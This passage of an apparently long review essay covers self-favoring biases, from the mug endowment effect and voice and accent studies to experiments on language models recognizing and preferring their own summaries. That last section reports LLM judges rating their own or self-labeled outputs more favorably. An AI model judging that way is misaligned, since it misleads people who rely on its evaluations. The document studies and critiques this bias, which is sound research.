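| 77 students, no price tags | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or some money, but sellers valued the mug at least twice as highly as choosers did. Because choosers valued it only somewhat more than buyers did, most of the gap between sellers and buyers seems to come from reluctance to part with the mug rather than to spend money.

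Money isn't necessary for the effect. In an earlier experiment by Knetsch, students who had received a mug could swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, and 89% kept the mug. Among students who started with the chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug. A third class started with neither object and chose between the two, and 56% took the mug.

### The pain of losing it, or the tie to the self

Kahneman and colleagues explained the gap by loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than gains of the same size. Suppose a student would get $3 worth of pleasure from having a mug, and losses count double. They would pay $3 to get the mug but want $6 to make up for losing it. On this account, owning the mug sets the starting point, so that going without it counts as a loss, but doesn't make the mug any nicer.

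The rival explanation is that people value the mug more because it is theirs, as Beggan's participants did with the insulator. The original experiments can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who owned a mug was also deciding whether to give it up.

In *Bad riddance or good rubbish?*, Morewedge, Shu and colleagues (2009) separated the effects of loss aversion and ownership by asking people who already owned a mug what they would pay for another just like it. These people were not being asked to give up their mug. If loss aversion causes the gap between what sellers demand and what buyers offer, they should offer about as much as any other buyer, or less, since a second mug is usually less useful than a first. If ownership causes the gap, they should offer about as much as sellers demand.

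Shu's own paper reports an experiment of this design with 90 students. Buyers without a mug valued one at $2.47 on average, sellers valued theirs at $4.26, and owners valued a second mug at $4.52. Owners and sellers also rated the mug more likable, at about 4.7 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for buyers. To test whether people would pay extra to complete a pair, Shu asked a fourth group, who had no mug, to price two at once. They valued the mugs at $2.22 each.

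In Shu's second experiment, 78 students, half of whom had received a mug, set mug prices on behalf of future participants. Whether the future participant would be buying or selling made no difference to the price. Students who owned a mug set an average price of $4.61, and the others set $3.56. The published paper reports a similar result for brokers who traded for other people. According to Big Think, buyers' and sellers' brokers agreed on the price of a mug, but both traded at higher prices when they owned an identical one.

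These results count against loss aversion as the main cause of the gap in this kind of experiment. They also bear on the item-level claim, that people favor a particular thing because they recognize it as their own. The students who offered $4.52 knew that the second mug wasn't theirs, but they valued it highly because it was like the one they owned. Owning one mug therefore raised the value they placed on others of its kind. They may still have needed to know that they owned the first mug for this to happen.

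In the second experiment, though, owners set higher prices than non-owners, but their predictions of how much the future participants would like the mug were no higher. Shu does not explain this difference.

A third account attributes owners' higher prices to a dislike of bad deals, rather than to loss or the self. Suppose again that someone would get $3 worth of use from a mug that shops sell for $6. They would offer $3 to buy it, but if they owned it they would refuse to sell for $3, even though they would be no worse off, because that seems a bad price for a $6 mug. Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick argued for this view in 2012, and the behavioral science blog Data Colada finds their evidence convincing. The view fits the Cornell prices, since the typical owner there asked for close to what the bookstore charged. It doesn't so easily explain why owners would pay more than other people for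 a second mug, because the shop price is the same for all buyers.

Data Colada accepts that ownership may produce some of the effect, but objects that ownership can't easily explain why the gap also appears when people only imagine being buyers or sellers. The objection is weaker if imagining owning something is enough to tie it to the self, as some experiments suggest.

### Holding a thing without owning it

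In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the gap between selling and buying prices came from participants misunderstanding the task, so they added practice rounds, anonymity and fuller explanations. An abstract quoted in the online post *Is the Endowment Effect Real?* reports that the gap appeared under the procedures of earlier studies and disappeared under a full set of controls. They concluded that the gap alone is not evidence for loss aversion. The gap alone is also not evidence that owners value objects more because they connect them to themselves, since that connection should still have raised sellers' prices once they understood the task.

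But Plott and Zeiler had also handed mugs to the buyers, as *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?* (Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd, 2025) points out. If holding a mug makes people value it more, this would have raised the buyers' prices and narrowed the gap. When Koh and Wong tested this in 2011, they kept the controls against misunderstanding but didn't give the buyers a mug to hold, and the gap came back. However, they also described the sale as a loss and removed hints about prices from the training, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

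Reb and Connolly ran a cleaner test in 2007, handing mugs to half of the sellers and half of the buyers. People who had a mug in front of them or in their hands valued it more than people who didn't, whether or not they owned it. They also felt more strongly that it was theirs. Kahneman and colleagues had run informal trials in which promising people a mug for later seemed to produce a weaker effect than putting one in their hands.

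This complicates the idea that people favor an object because they know it is theirs. The buyers in Reb and Connolly's experiment knew that the mug belonged to someone else, and the people who were promised a mug knew that it would be theirs. Some of the effect seems to depend on a feeling of ownership, which can differ from what people know about who owns the object.

Touch can also make people pay more for an object because it feels nice. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd found that buyers would pay more for a pen with a soft grip when they could touch it, especially if they relied on touch to judge products. In 2011 Shu and Peck made a pen unpleasant to hold by rolling its sticky grip in black sand. Touching it strengthened the owners' feeling that the pen was theirs but lowered the price they put on it. So a feeling of ownership is not enough to make people value something more if they dislike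 it.

### How value could pass from a person to a mug

If owning an object in itself makes people value it more, something must connect the object to the owner's good opinion of themselves. Bertram Gawronski, Galen Bodenhausen and Andrew Becker proposed in 2007 that owners associate the object with themselves, and that their good feelings about themselves then spread to it, much as they seem to spread to the letters of their names. They called this associative self-anchoring. According to LeBarr and Shedden's summary of the evidence in *Psychological ownership* (2017), people showed more positive automatic reactions to an object they owned than to one they had rejected, and the difference was larger in people whose automatic reactions to themselves were more positive.

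LeBarr and Shedden looked directly for the link between self and object. At the start of each session, an experimenter put two pencil cases on the table, one for herself and one as a gift for the participant. Each held a notebook, a pencil and a sharpener, all in one color for the participant and another for the experimenter. Each person wrote their name in their own notebook, and then the objects were taken out of the room.

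The participants next took an Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. The words either described the participant or didn't, and the pictures showed the two sets of objects. In one part of the test, participants used the same key for words about themselves and the color of their own objects. In the other, they used the same key for words about themselves and the color of the experimenter's objects. If people link their new pencil to themselves, they should be faster in the first part.

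People responded faster when the self shared a response key with their own objects (652 milliseconds on average) than when it shared one with the experimenter's (719). With photographs of things participants already owned, such as their shoes and keys, the times were 635 and 731 milliseconds. The gap looks larger for these older possessions, but the difference was not statistically significant among the 34 people analyzed.

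Participants had to sort the pictures by color, so they didn't need to think about who owned what. Eight people guessed the experiment was about ownership, and excluding them didn't change the results. The link can evidently form within minutes and affect behavior even when ownership is irrelevant to the task. But participants had learned who owned each object before they began, so the experiment doesn't show that the link could form without that knowledge. They had also handled only their own objects.

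The study also does not show that associating objects with the self makes people like them. Participants clearly preferred their old possessions to the experimenter's, but their preference for their new ones fell just short of significance. If the association directly caused liking, we would expect a clearer preference for the new objects, since participants had already linked them to themselves. A larger study might find that the association is weaker for new objects after all, or that liking takes longer to develop.

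If people's feelings about themselves carry over to their possessions, those who feel bad about themselves should find their possessions less attractive, and studying them gives better evidence. Wiebenga and Fennis (2012), in *Me, Myself, and Ikea*, tested this idea with brand names that begin with "I" or "my." People generally liked these names better than others, even after the researchers accounted for the brands' familiarity, but they liked them less when they evaluated themselves negatively. Familiarity doesn't predict that reversal. However, a pronoun in a brand name is a much looser tie than ownership, so the result may not hold for owned objects such as mugs.

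Names provide some support. In *How much do you like your name?*, Gebauer, Riketta and colleagues (2008) found that people who thought better of themselves tended to like their full names more, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.38 on two self-esteem questionnaires. The average correlation for initials is only 0.12. In a second study, the researchers asked people what had guided their ratings. Of the 139 who replied, 129 said it was how much they liked their name, and nobody mentioned their opinion of themselves. This suggests that people can know something is theirs without knowing why they like it.

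People don't always favor something they know is their own. *The relationship between endowment and ownership effects in memory across cultures* reports that Western participants put a higher value on items they owned, whereas East Asian participants did not. In the Western group, this bias was associated with better memory for owned items, which suggests that the self is involved. Both groups presumably understood which items were theirs, so the difference must lie in what ownership meant to them. A universal dislike of losses would not explain this difference by itself.

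### Whether it takes a concept of self

If a possession gains value through its tie to the self, perhaps only creatures with some concept of themselves can show the effect. Bruce Hood and colleagues studied this question in preschool children in 2016. Some children made a picture of themselves, and others made one of a friend or a farm scene. The children then judged toys, including one of their own and an identical one that belonged to someone else. Only those who had made pictures of themselves valued their own toy more highly than the identical one.

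All the children had been told which toy was theirs, but only those whose attention was drawn to themselves showed the effect, so knowing they owned the toy wasn't enough to produce it. This doesn't show that the other children lacked a concept of self, since most children recognize themselves in a mirror by about age two, well before preschool. Making a picture of themselves might also have put children in a good mood or made them more possessive, and either could raise the value they placed on a toy without any new link between the toy and the self.

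Other primates offer a different kind of test, because some species recognize themselves in mirrors and others apparently don't. In the standard mirror test, introduced by the psychologist Gordon Gallup in 1970, an experimenter marks an animal's face where it can see the mark only in a mirror. The animal passes if it uses its reflection to touch the mark on its own face. Many chimpanzees pass, but capuchin monkeys have generally failed. Capuchins still react differently to their reflection than to an unfamiliar monkey, so they don't simply take it for a stranger.

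In 2008 Venkat Lakshminarayanan, Keith Chen and Laurie Santos tested capuchins that had learned to trade with people. They found two foods, fruit and cereal, that the monkeys liked about equally, then gave a monkey one and let it trade for the other. The monkeys mostly kept the food they started with. They understood the exchange, since they would trade for a much better food. They kept their food even when the experimenters added a little extra to make up for the trouble of trading.

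Sarah Brosnan and colleagues had reported a similar result for chimpanzees in 2007. When offered a choice between peanut butter and frozen juice, 58% of the chimpanzees took the peanut butter. When they were given the peanut butter first, 79% kept it rather than trade it for juice, and when they were given the juice first, 58% kept it. The effect disappeared when the researchers used toys instead of food. In 2011 Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues found that four species of great ape were likewise reluctant to trade away food but not tools.

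Given the capuchin results, an animal probably doesn't need to recognize itself in a mirror to hold on to what it has. The chimpanzees' willingness to trade toys suggests that passing the mirror test doesn't guarantee the effect. But a simpler sense of self could still play a role. A monkey may know which food is in its own hand without understanding that the face in the mirror is its own, and that knowledge could be enough to make it keep the food.

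It's also unclear whether the animals were doing the same thing as the students. A monkey that won't let go of a piece of fruit may value it more because it is "mine," or it may have evolved to be wary of giving up food when another animal might give nothing in return. The trades measure what an animal will give up, but they don't test for the effects seen in Beggan's ratings or in the students who paid extra for a second mug, which are the results that loss aversion has most trouble explaining. A closer test would give a monkey one kind of food and see whether it then worked harder to get more of the same kind.

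## One's own voice, face and arguments when their source is hidden

The students with mugs always knew which mug was theirs. To find out whether people favor their own things without knowing they are theirs, an experimenter needs something that comes from the person but that they may not recognize, such as a recording of their voice. *VoiceMorph* (2025), a study of voices that blend the listener's own with someone else's, explains that speakers hear themselves through bone as well as air. A recording captures only the sound that travels through air, so it doesn't match the voice they are used to.

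### Wolff's disguised records

The psychologist Werner Wolff began experiments of this kind in 1925 and collected his results from Germany, Spain and the United States in *The expression of personality* (Wolff and Murphy, 1943). People judged personality from disguised records of voices, hands and handwriting, without knowing that some were their own. They often failed to recognize themselves, yet they judged their own records more extremely than other people's and, on the whole, more favorably.

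Wippler-De Bruin (1972), in *Unrecognized self-judgments*, replicated the effect with distorted handwriting and compared three explanations. Wolff's psychoanalytic explanation was that people repress the recognition and see in the record the person they wish to be. Wippler-De Bruin found this the least satisfactory of the three, because repression is supposed to keep painful things out of mind and these judgments were flattering.

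C. W. Huntley, who published his own experiments in 1940, thought that people strive for self-esteem automatically, without being able to report it. In his account, people judge their own record most favorably when they half recognize it, and become more moderate once they fully recognize it because they fear seeming conceited. The remaining explanation is that judging a series of unfamiliar records makes people slightly uneasy, and their own record reassures them because something about it is familiar, even if they don't notice this.

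In Huntley's account, full recognition doesn't produce the most favorable judgments, although it should if recognition simply caused favoring. But modesty may change only what people are willing to write down, and the high ratings at partial recognition suggest that a faint sense of "that might be me" matters. Wippler-De Bruin noticed that if the effect depends on recognition below awareness, it is hard to justify calling the judgments "unrecognized." Without a separate sign of recognition, Wolff's results can't show whether favoring depends on recognition.

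### Rating one's own voice

Hughes and Harrison (2013), in *I like My Voice Better*, asked 80 men and women to rate the attractiveness of recorded voices without telling them that their own voice was among them. According to Newswise's *Hate the sound of your voice*, the speakers counted from one to ten, and each participant heard three samples of their own voice.

Participants rated their own voices as more attractive than other people rated them. Both ratings were of the same voices, so a difference in voice quality can't explain the gap. Participants also rated their own voices above the other voices they heard, so they weren't just rating every voice generously. Hughes and Harrison suggest calling this vocal implicit egotism, after the implicit egotism hypothesis about names and life choices.

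The evidence is weakest on how many people recognized themselves. Newswise reports that the researchers believe most participants didn't, but a count would be more convincing. Even a minority who noticed and gave themselves top marks could raise the average for the whole group.

The finding may seem odd, since people often complain about how they sound on recordings. Hughes made the same point to Nemo (2021), in *Why the Sound of Your Voice Makes You Cringe*. People may like their voice until they learn whose it is, which would fit Huntley's idea that full recognition makes people more modest. But someone who complains about a recording is probably comparing it with the voice they hear when they speak, whereas the participants were comparing their recorded voice with strangers' voices. A person can therefore be disappointed by how they sound on a recording and still rate that voice above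 those of strangers.

Later studies also found that people rate their own voices as more attractive than other people's. *One's own and similar voices are more attractive than other voices* (2019) describes two experiments. The first used recordings of numbers, vowels and words spoken by people of the participant's own sex, and the second found that the preference extended to altered versions of the participant's voice. *Mechanism underlying the self-enhancement effect of voice attractiveness evaluation* (2020) added a friend's voice to separate the effect of a good opinion of oneself from that of familiarity, and people still favored their own. A friend's voice is an imperfect control, though, because people are used to hearing it as it sounds in a recording, which isn't true of their own voice.

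### One's own accent in a man's voice

In *My English sounds better than yours*, the most careful of the voice experiments, Mitterer, Eger and Reinisch (2020) asked why Germans laugh at German accents in English and then make the same mistakes themselves. They recorded 24 German women reading 60 English sentences, then used software to make the recordings sound male by multiplying the pitch by about 0.59 and lowering the resonances of the voice by about a fifth. This left the accent intact but made the speaker hard to identify.

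Four to eight weeks later, the women came back and graded the pronunciation from 1 (good) to 6 (poor), as in German schools. Each woman heard her own altered voice and three others. The researchers had ranked all the accents with the help of trained raters and chose the voices so that every woman heard one from each quarter of the ranking.

On average, the women rated their own accent 2.09 and the others 2.59, with lower scores being better. Real differences in accent can't explain this, because the statistical model compared each woman's rating of herself with other women's ratings of her. The gap was about as large as the gap between neighboring quarters of the ranking, so a woman with an average accent would think hers better than three out of four.

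Only three women said afterward that they had recognized their own voice, and one of them thought every voice she heard was hers. Leaving out these three didn't change the result. This is good evidence that people can favor their own speech without being able to identify it.

After grading the accents, the women rated how much each voice sounded like them, from 1 (a lot) to 6 (not at all). They gave their own altered voice 2.00 on average and the other voices 3.25, so they did notice some resemblance. But the women who found their altered voice most like their own didn't grade it most generously, as they should have if this sense of resemblance caused the favoring. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship.

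A woman gave another speaker a better grade when that speaker sounded more like her. This suggests that the women were responding to an accent like their own, whoever was speaking.

Mitterer and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. One is mere exposure, since learners hear their own accent whenever they speak the language. The other is that people find their own accent easier to understand, and an accent that takes less effort to follow may sound better. In an earlier experiment, German learners heard recordings of words such as "bet" and "bat" and had to say which was which. They did better with recordings of themselves than with recordings of other learners. Neither explanation requires the listener to know whose voice it is or to think well of herself. If either is right, the women favored their own accent because they had heard it for years, and someone who had spent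 those years listening to a different accent might favor that one instead.

### One's own argument under another name

Hiding the source had the opposite effect with arguments. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) suspected that people are easily satisfied with their own arguments but check other people's carefully, at least when they disagree. Other people's arguments may really be worse, which makes a direct comparison difficult, so the researchers gave people their own arguments back as someone else's.

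In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly changes a person's answer and sees whether they notice. In one, people rated moral statements, and the experimenters used sleight of hand to reverse some of the statements. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and gave detailed arguments for the opposite view, which they thought was their own.

For the new experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online and explained each answer. For example, they might read that a shop sells apples and that none of its apples are organic, then have to decide what follows about the shop's fruit. The valid answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic, though it is tempting to conclude that none of the fruit is organic.

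The participants then saw all five problems again. Each time, the researchers reminded them of their own answer, showed them a different answer and argument from "another participant," and let them change their mind. On the fourth problem, the researchers swapped the two answers and their arguments. Suppose Dana had wrongly answered that none of the fruit was organic. The researchers now told her that she had given the valid answer, and presented her real answer and explanation as another participant's. If she had been right, they would have told her that she had given the most common wrong answer.

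When the researchers explained the trick at the end, 53% said they had noticed it. This is probably too high, because only 32% of those people could say which problem the researchers had altered. A second experiment with 174 people had a similar result, with 46% saying they had noticed. The researchers then looked at everyone else:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not notice | 108 | 86 |
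| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

More than half of these people rejected an argument they had written and found good enough a few minutes earlier. They were also fairly good at telling which of their arguments deserved to be rejected. In the first experiment, 41% originally solved the altered problem correctly, and 62% had the right answer by the end.

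The second experiment tested whether people improved only because they were seeing the problems again. They gave a quick answer first, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they wrote. Their average score stayed at 2.9 out of 5. Of the 86 people who later missed the trick, only 19 changed their answer to the crucial problem while writing their argument, and those 19 gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones. People became more discerning only after they read on the screen that the argument was someone else's.

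The swap changed both the argument's label and the answer Dana was told she had given, so she now had a reason to disagree with the argument's conclusion. Rejecting her own argument meant keeping the answer that the screen showed as hers. If people simply tend to keep whatever answer they believe is theirs, they would keep their real answer while defending it and the false one after the swap. Many would then seem to reject their own arguments even though they had not read them critically.

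Sticking with the answer on the screen can't fully explain the result, because people who did only that would have rejected good and bad arguments equally often. Still, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. To do that, the researchers would need to show people an argument whose conclusion they still accept and change only the name on it.

The people who missed the trick may also have been unusual. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the altered problem correctly noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had not. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the study, suggests that some of the people who missed it may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. Someone who barely thought about an argument while writing it has little reason to defend it later.

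### Why hiding the source affects them differently

People favored their own voice when they didn't know it was theirs, but not their own argument. One likely reason is that the experimenters hid the source in different ways. The women in the accent experiment had no information about who was speaking. In the argument experiment, the experimenters told people that their own argument was someone else's and that someone else's was theirs, and many accepted this.

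*Listen to yourself! Prioritization of self-associated and own voice cues* examined how people respond to their own voice when it carries a label other than "self," though it measured speed and accuracy rather than liking. Participants learned to link three voices with the labels "self," "friend" and "stranger," and then judged whether a voice matched the label on the screen. One of the voices was their own. Even when it stood for "stranger," they were more accurate at spotting a wrong label for it than for the other two voices, so the label did not cancel the advantage of their real voice. Attention and preference may work differently, however, and the voices were not disguised to prevent participants from recognizing their own.

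Familiarity may be another reason. A woman who has spoken English with the same accent for ten years has heard that accent thousands of times, while Dana had seen her argument only once, when she typed it. If long exposure leads people to favor something of their own without recognizing it, they would be unlikely to favor a new argument in this way.

The tasks also differ in whether they have a correct answer. There is none for how attractive a voice is, so a vague good feeling can decide the rating, whereas someone who checks the answer to a logic problem can find a reason to override that feeling. Accents fall somewhere in between, because the women largely agreed with the trained raters about which of the other speakers were better but still graded their own too highly.

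These explanations are after the fact, since no single experiment compared voices with arguments. But the argument experiment does establish that people don't always favor something they produced, even minutes later. The accent experiment shows equally clearly that people can favor something without being able to say it was theirs, though it tested only 24 women from one university.

### Picking the more attractive face

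Faces are harder to hide from their owners. In *The Effect of Romantic Relationships on the Evaluation of the Attractiveness of One's Own Face*, a 2018 study, single men and women rated their own faces as more attractive than other people of the same sex did. But they knew the faces were their own, so we can't tell from this result whether their higher ratings depended on recognizing themselves.

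In their 2008 paper *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch tested how people recognize their own face, rather than how much they like it when they don't know it is theirs. They blended a photograph of each participant to different degrees with a more attractive or less attractive face. Participants then picked the photograph they thought was real from a range that included the original. They tended to choose a version more attractive than the original. They also found their own face among other people's faster when the researchers had made it more attractive. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Face-off*, the paper claims that people see themselves as better looking than they are.

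Here self-favoring shaped recognition, because the participants' flattering idea of their own face influenced which picture they accepted as theirs. They still recognized themselves in a broad sense, since every version was partly their own face, but they got the details wrong in a predictable direction.

The bias also appeared when people picked out a friend's face, but not the face of someone they hardly knew, so it isn't unique to the self. People may have a flattering mental picture of anyone they like, or of anyone they know well, and the experiment doesn't fully separate these two explanations. The bias was stronger in people who scored higher on indirect measures of self-worth, but not in people who rated themselves higher on questionnaires. This suggests that people weren't deliberately choosing the picture that would make them look good.

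Memory could be one source of the flattery. Wen and Kawabata (2014) proposed that people remember their own face as more beautiful than it is, which would explain why so many complain that they don't photograph well. Someone could then compare each picture honestly with their memory and still pick one that flatters them.

People's feelings about themselves may affect whether they recognize themselves. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) had people succeed or fail at a task and then identify recorded voices as their own or someone else's. Those who had failed were more likely to mistake their own voice for a stranger's, while those who had succeeded were more likely to mistake a stranger's voice for their own. The researchers concluded that some of these mistakes were self-deception, which they defined as holding two contradictory beliefs at once, being unaware of one, and having a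 motive for staying unaware.

Their evidence for the hidden belief included skin responses, small changes in sweating that can reveal a reaction the person doesn't report. Sometimes participants had a skin response to their own voice but said it was someone else's. Other psychologists ran their own experiments and argued that self-deception isn't needed to explain such mismatches. A voice that sounds only faintly familiar might cause a skin response without making the person confident that it is theirs. The dispute also matters for the other voice experiments, because they relied on what people said. Some participants who reported no recognition might still have had a skin response to their own voice.

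Another, simpler explanation for the pattern of mistakes is that success and failure change how willing people are to claim a voice rather than how well they can tell voices apart. People who become reluctant to say "that's me" will miss their own voice more often but claim fewer strangers' voices, and people who become eager to say it will do the reverse. Language models' answers about authorship raise a similar problem, since some models claim nearly every text and many claim whichever text looks better.

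## Models fine-tuned to recognize their own summaries

An experimenter can disguise a person's voice but can't easily make that person better at recognizing it, whereas language models are easier to change. Panickssery and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced the recognition hypothesis for models, trained two models to pick out their own writing and then checked whether the models also favored it more.

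### Recognition and preference before training

The experiment used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail (CNN for short). Each article came with a human-written summary, which was one sentence in XSUM and a few short highlights in CNN. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarized the same articles in the same formats.

GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from other writers' 73.5% of the time. The other two models performed close to chance, and Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. The average scores below weight each answer by its probability, and a score of 0.5 means no lean either way.

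| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM recognition | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| XSUM preference | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| CNN recognition | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| CNN preference | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

GPT-4 was the best at recognizing its own summaries and also favored them most, as the hypothesis predicts. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Llama 2's results add almost no evidence. On the CNN articles, it changed its answer to both questions in practically every pair when the researchers swapped the two summaries, so its scores there reflect almost entirely position bias. The ranking also seems to depend on the task. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-4 at recognizing its own ten-sentence fables.

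GPT-4 may have favored its own summaries because they were better. To check this, the researchers hired 20 annotators, who made 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summary to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favored its own CNN summaries much more strongly, but its score of 0.912 also covers comparisons with human-written summaries, which the annotators didn't judge.

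The models' scores also conflicted with one another. If two judges agree about a pair of their summaries, the scores they give their own should add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3. The actual totals were above 1, so at least some of the time both judges preferred their own summaries. In those cases, if one summary really was better, one of the judges was wrong.

### Training on 500 articles

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles from one of the two collections. Each training example contained an article and two summaries, one of them written by the model, and the model learned to identify its own by answering "1" or "2". None of the examples involved judging which summary was better. The researchers tested the trained models on 500 other articles from the same collection and on articles from the second collection.

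GPT-3.5 quickly learned to recognize its own summaries. On XSUM, its recognition score rose from 0.535 to 0.631 after two training examples, 0.674 after ten, and 0.896 after the full 500 articles. Its preference for its own summaries rose too, from 0.582 to 0.618, 0.657 and 0.898. Training on one collection also raised both scores on the other, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of one set of articles.

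Panickssery and colleagues report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after the full training. This fits GPT-3.5 better than Llama 2, whose average recognition score after the same training never exceeded 0.793. Llama 2 comes close to 90% only if one excludes pairs where the order of the summaries changed its answer. After training on XSUM, it was right in both orders for 65.4% of the XSUM pairs and wrong in both for 8.4%, so it was right in 89% of the pairs it answered consistently.

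The researchers found that models that recognized their own summaries better also favored them more. The relationship was roughly linear across all the models, trained and untrained. In 2026, St. Amand and colleagues found that training newer models to recognize their own text also raised their preference for it.

### Attempts to rule out other causes

Fine-tuning might increase self-preference whatever it teaches. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of the two models on unrelated tasks with the same format. Some copies learned to say which summary was longer, had more vowels or was easier to read. Others learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. If fine-tuning in general had increased self-preference without affecting recognition, these copies should have fallen above the line, but they fell along it. The scores for GPT-3.5 show this clearly:

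| GPT-3.5's training | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, on CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Length, on CNN | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowels, on CNN | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Readability, on CNN | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
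| Always "1", on CNN | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Llama 2's scores are harder to trust. After this training on CNN, the paper gives the model a recognition score of 0.949 on CNN articles. But a separate count in Panickssery and colleagues' first version shows that the order of the summaries decided 97.6% of the same model's answers. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a model that always answers "1" should score 0.5 after the researchers average the two orders.

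The researchers also considered the reverse explanation, that models recognize their summaries because those summaries are better. They had the trained models write new summaries and asked judges to compare these with the originals. The judges slightly preferred the originals, with an average preference of 0.46 for the new summaries, so training hadn't improved the models' summaries.

This doesn't rule out the quality heuristic, in which a judge claims as its own whichever text it thinks is better. The test measured how well the models wrote summaries, but the heuristic affects how a model reads them. If GPT-3.5 answers the authorship question by picking the summary it prefers, training could make its answers more accurate by changing what it prefers.

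In the last check, which needed no training, the researchers asked the preference question again with a writer's name beside each summary. The names were sometimes correct and sometimes swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with the correct names to 0.32 with the swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Both models therefore favored the summary labeled with their name, even when another writer had produced it.

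Swapping the names made little difference on CNN, where GPT-4's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89 and GPT-3.5's from 0.46 to 0.40. GPT-4 already strongly preferred its own CNN summaries without names, so whatever it preferred about them may have outweighed the label. Llama 2's scores didn't fall on either collection. Where the names did matter, they changed whom the judge took to be the author, which isn't the same as recognizing a text from its wording. GPT-4 might also favor a summary labeled "GPT-4" because people have written about GPT-4 as a strong model.

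### Why the straight line proves less than it seems to

The control-trained models were meant to show that the link between recognition and preference holds after other kinds of training. They also show that a model can fit this pattern without recognizing its own work.

On CNN articles, the copy of GPT-3.5 trained to compare lengths scored 0.169 on recognition, far below chance, so it usually attributed its own summaries to someone else. It also usually preferred the other summaries, with a preference score of 0.188 for its own. The simplest explanation is that the model chose by length, or something close to it, whichever question the researchers asked. Longer texts usually have more vowels, which would explain why training on vowels had almost the same effect. Readability formulas favor short sentences, and training on readability moved both scores in the opposite direction.

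Any model that gives the same answer to both questions, such as the one that always answers "1", will have equal scores for recognition and preference. A linear relationship between the scores could therefore mean that models favor what they recognize, or that training on one question carries over to another with very similar wording.

In the first version of their paper, Panickssery and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a model has to recognize its writing by some cue, so if it uses wordiness, then wordiness is how recognition works and shouldn't count as a rival explanation. That argument is fair when the cue leads the model to its own text, but it doesn't help with the length-trained GPT-3.5, which mostly labeled other writers' summaries as its own. That model's scores could still fit the weaker claim that judges favor whatever they label as their own, correctly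 or not, but they fit picking by length just as well.

GPT-3.5's answers after recognition training also look like carryover. After training on XSUM, it correctly identified its own summary in both orders in 84.8% of the XSUM pairs and preferred its own in both orders in 85.1%. It chose the other summary in both orders in 5.7% of pairs when asked about authorship and 5.5% when asked about preference. We would expect such similar figures if the model were answering the authorship question both times, but also if recognition completely determined preference, so the totals can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

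As another side effect, training made the models more confident in all their pairwise answers. This can raise a preference score even if the underlying preference stays the same. Suppose a judge mildly prefers its own summary but is mostly swayed by position, so it gives that summary 0.9 when it appears first and 0.2 when it appears second, an average of 0.55. If training teaches the judge to ignore position, it might give 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. The judge now looks far more biased, though it may only be acting more consistently on a preference it already had.

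After GPT-3.5 was trained on XSUM, the share of its preferences on that dataset that depended on the order of the summaries fell from 58% to 9%. But among the pairs where order made no difference, GPT-3.5 chose its own summary 72% of the time before training and 94% afterward. Less sensitivity to order therefore explains only part of the rise in its preference for its own summaries.

The CNN results are stronger evidence that the preference itself changed. Before training, GPT-3.5 favored its own summary in 31% of the CNN pairs it judged consistently. Greater confidence alone should have strengthened its preference for other writers' summaries. But after training on CNN articles, it favored its own in 99% of the consistent pairs. Training reversed the preference, either by teaching the model to favor summaries it recognized as its own or to answer both questions the same way.

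### Rating one summary at a time

The single-text format helps separate these two possibilities because the model answers yes or no about authorship but rates quality from 1 to 5, so it can't just repeat its authorship answer. The researchers calculated a preference score by dividing the rating of the model's own summary by the sum of that rating and the other writer's. If GPT-3.5 gives its own summary a 4 and a human's summary a 2.4, the score is 4 / 6.4 = 0.625. They calculated recognition scores in the same way from the probability of a "yes".

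The first version of the paper reports these scores for GPT-3.5 on CNN articles, before and after it learned to recognize its CNN summaries in pairs:

| Other writer | Recognition, before and after | Preference, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.493 → 0.721 | 0.492 → 0.494 |
| Llama 2 | 0.502 → 0.723 | 0.502 → 0.512 |
| Claude 2 | 0.498 → 0.806 | 0.499 → 0.538 |
| Human | 0.518 → 0.888 | 0.516 → 0.625 |

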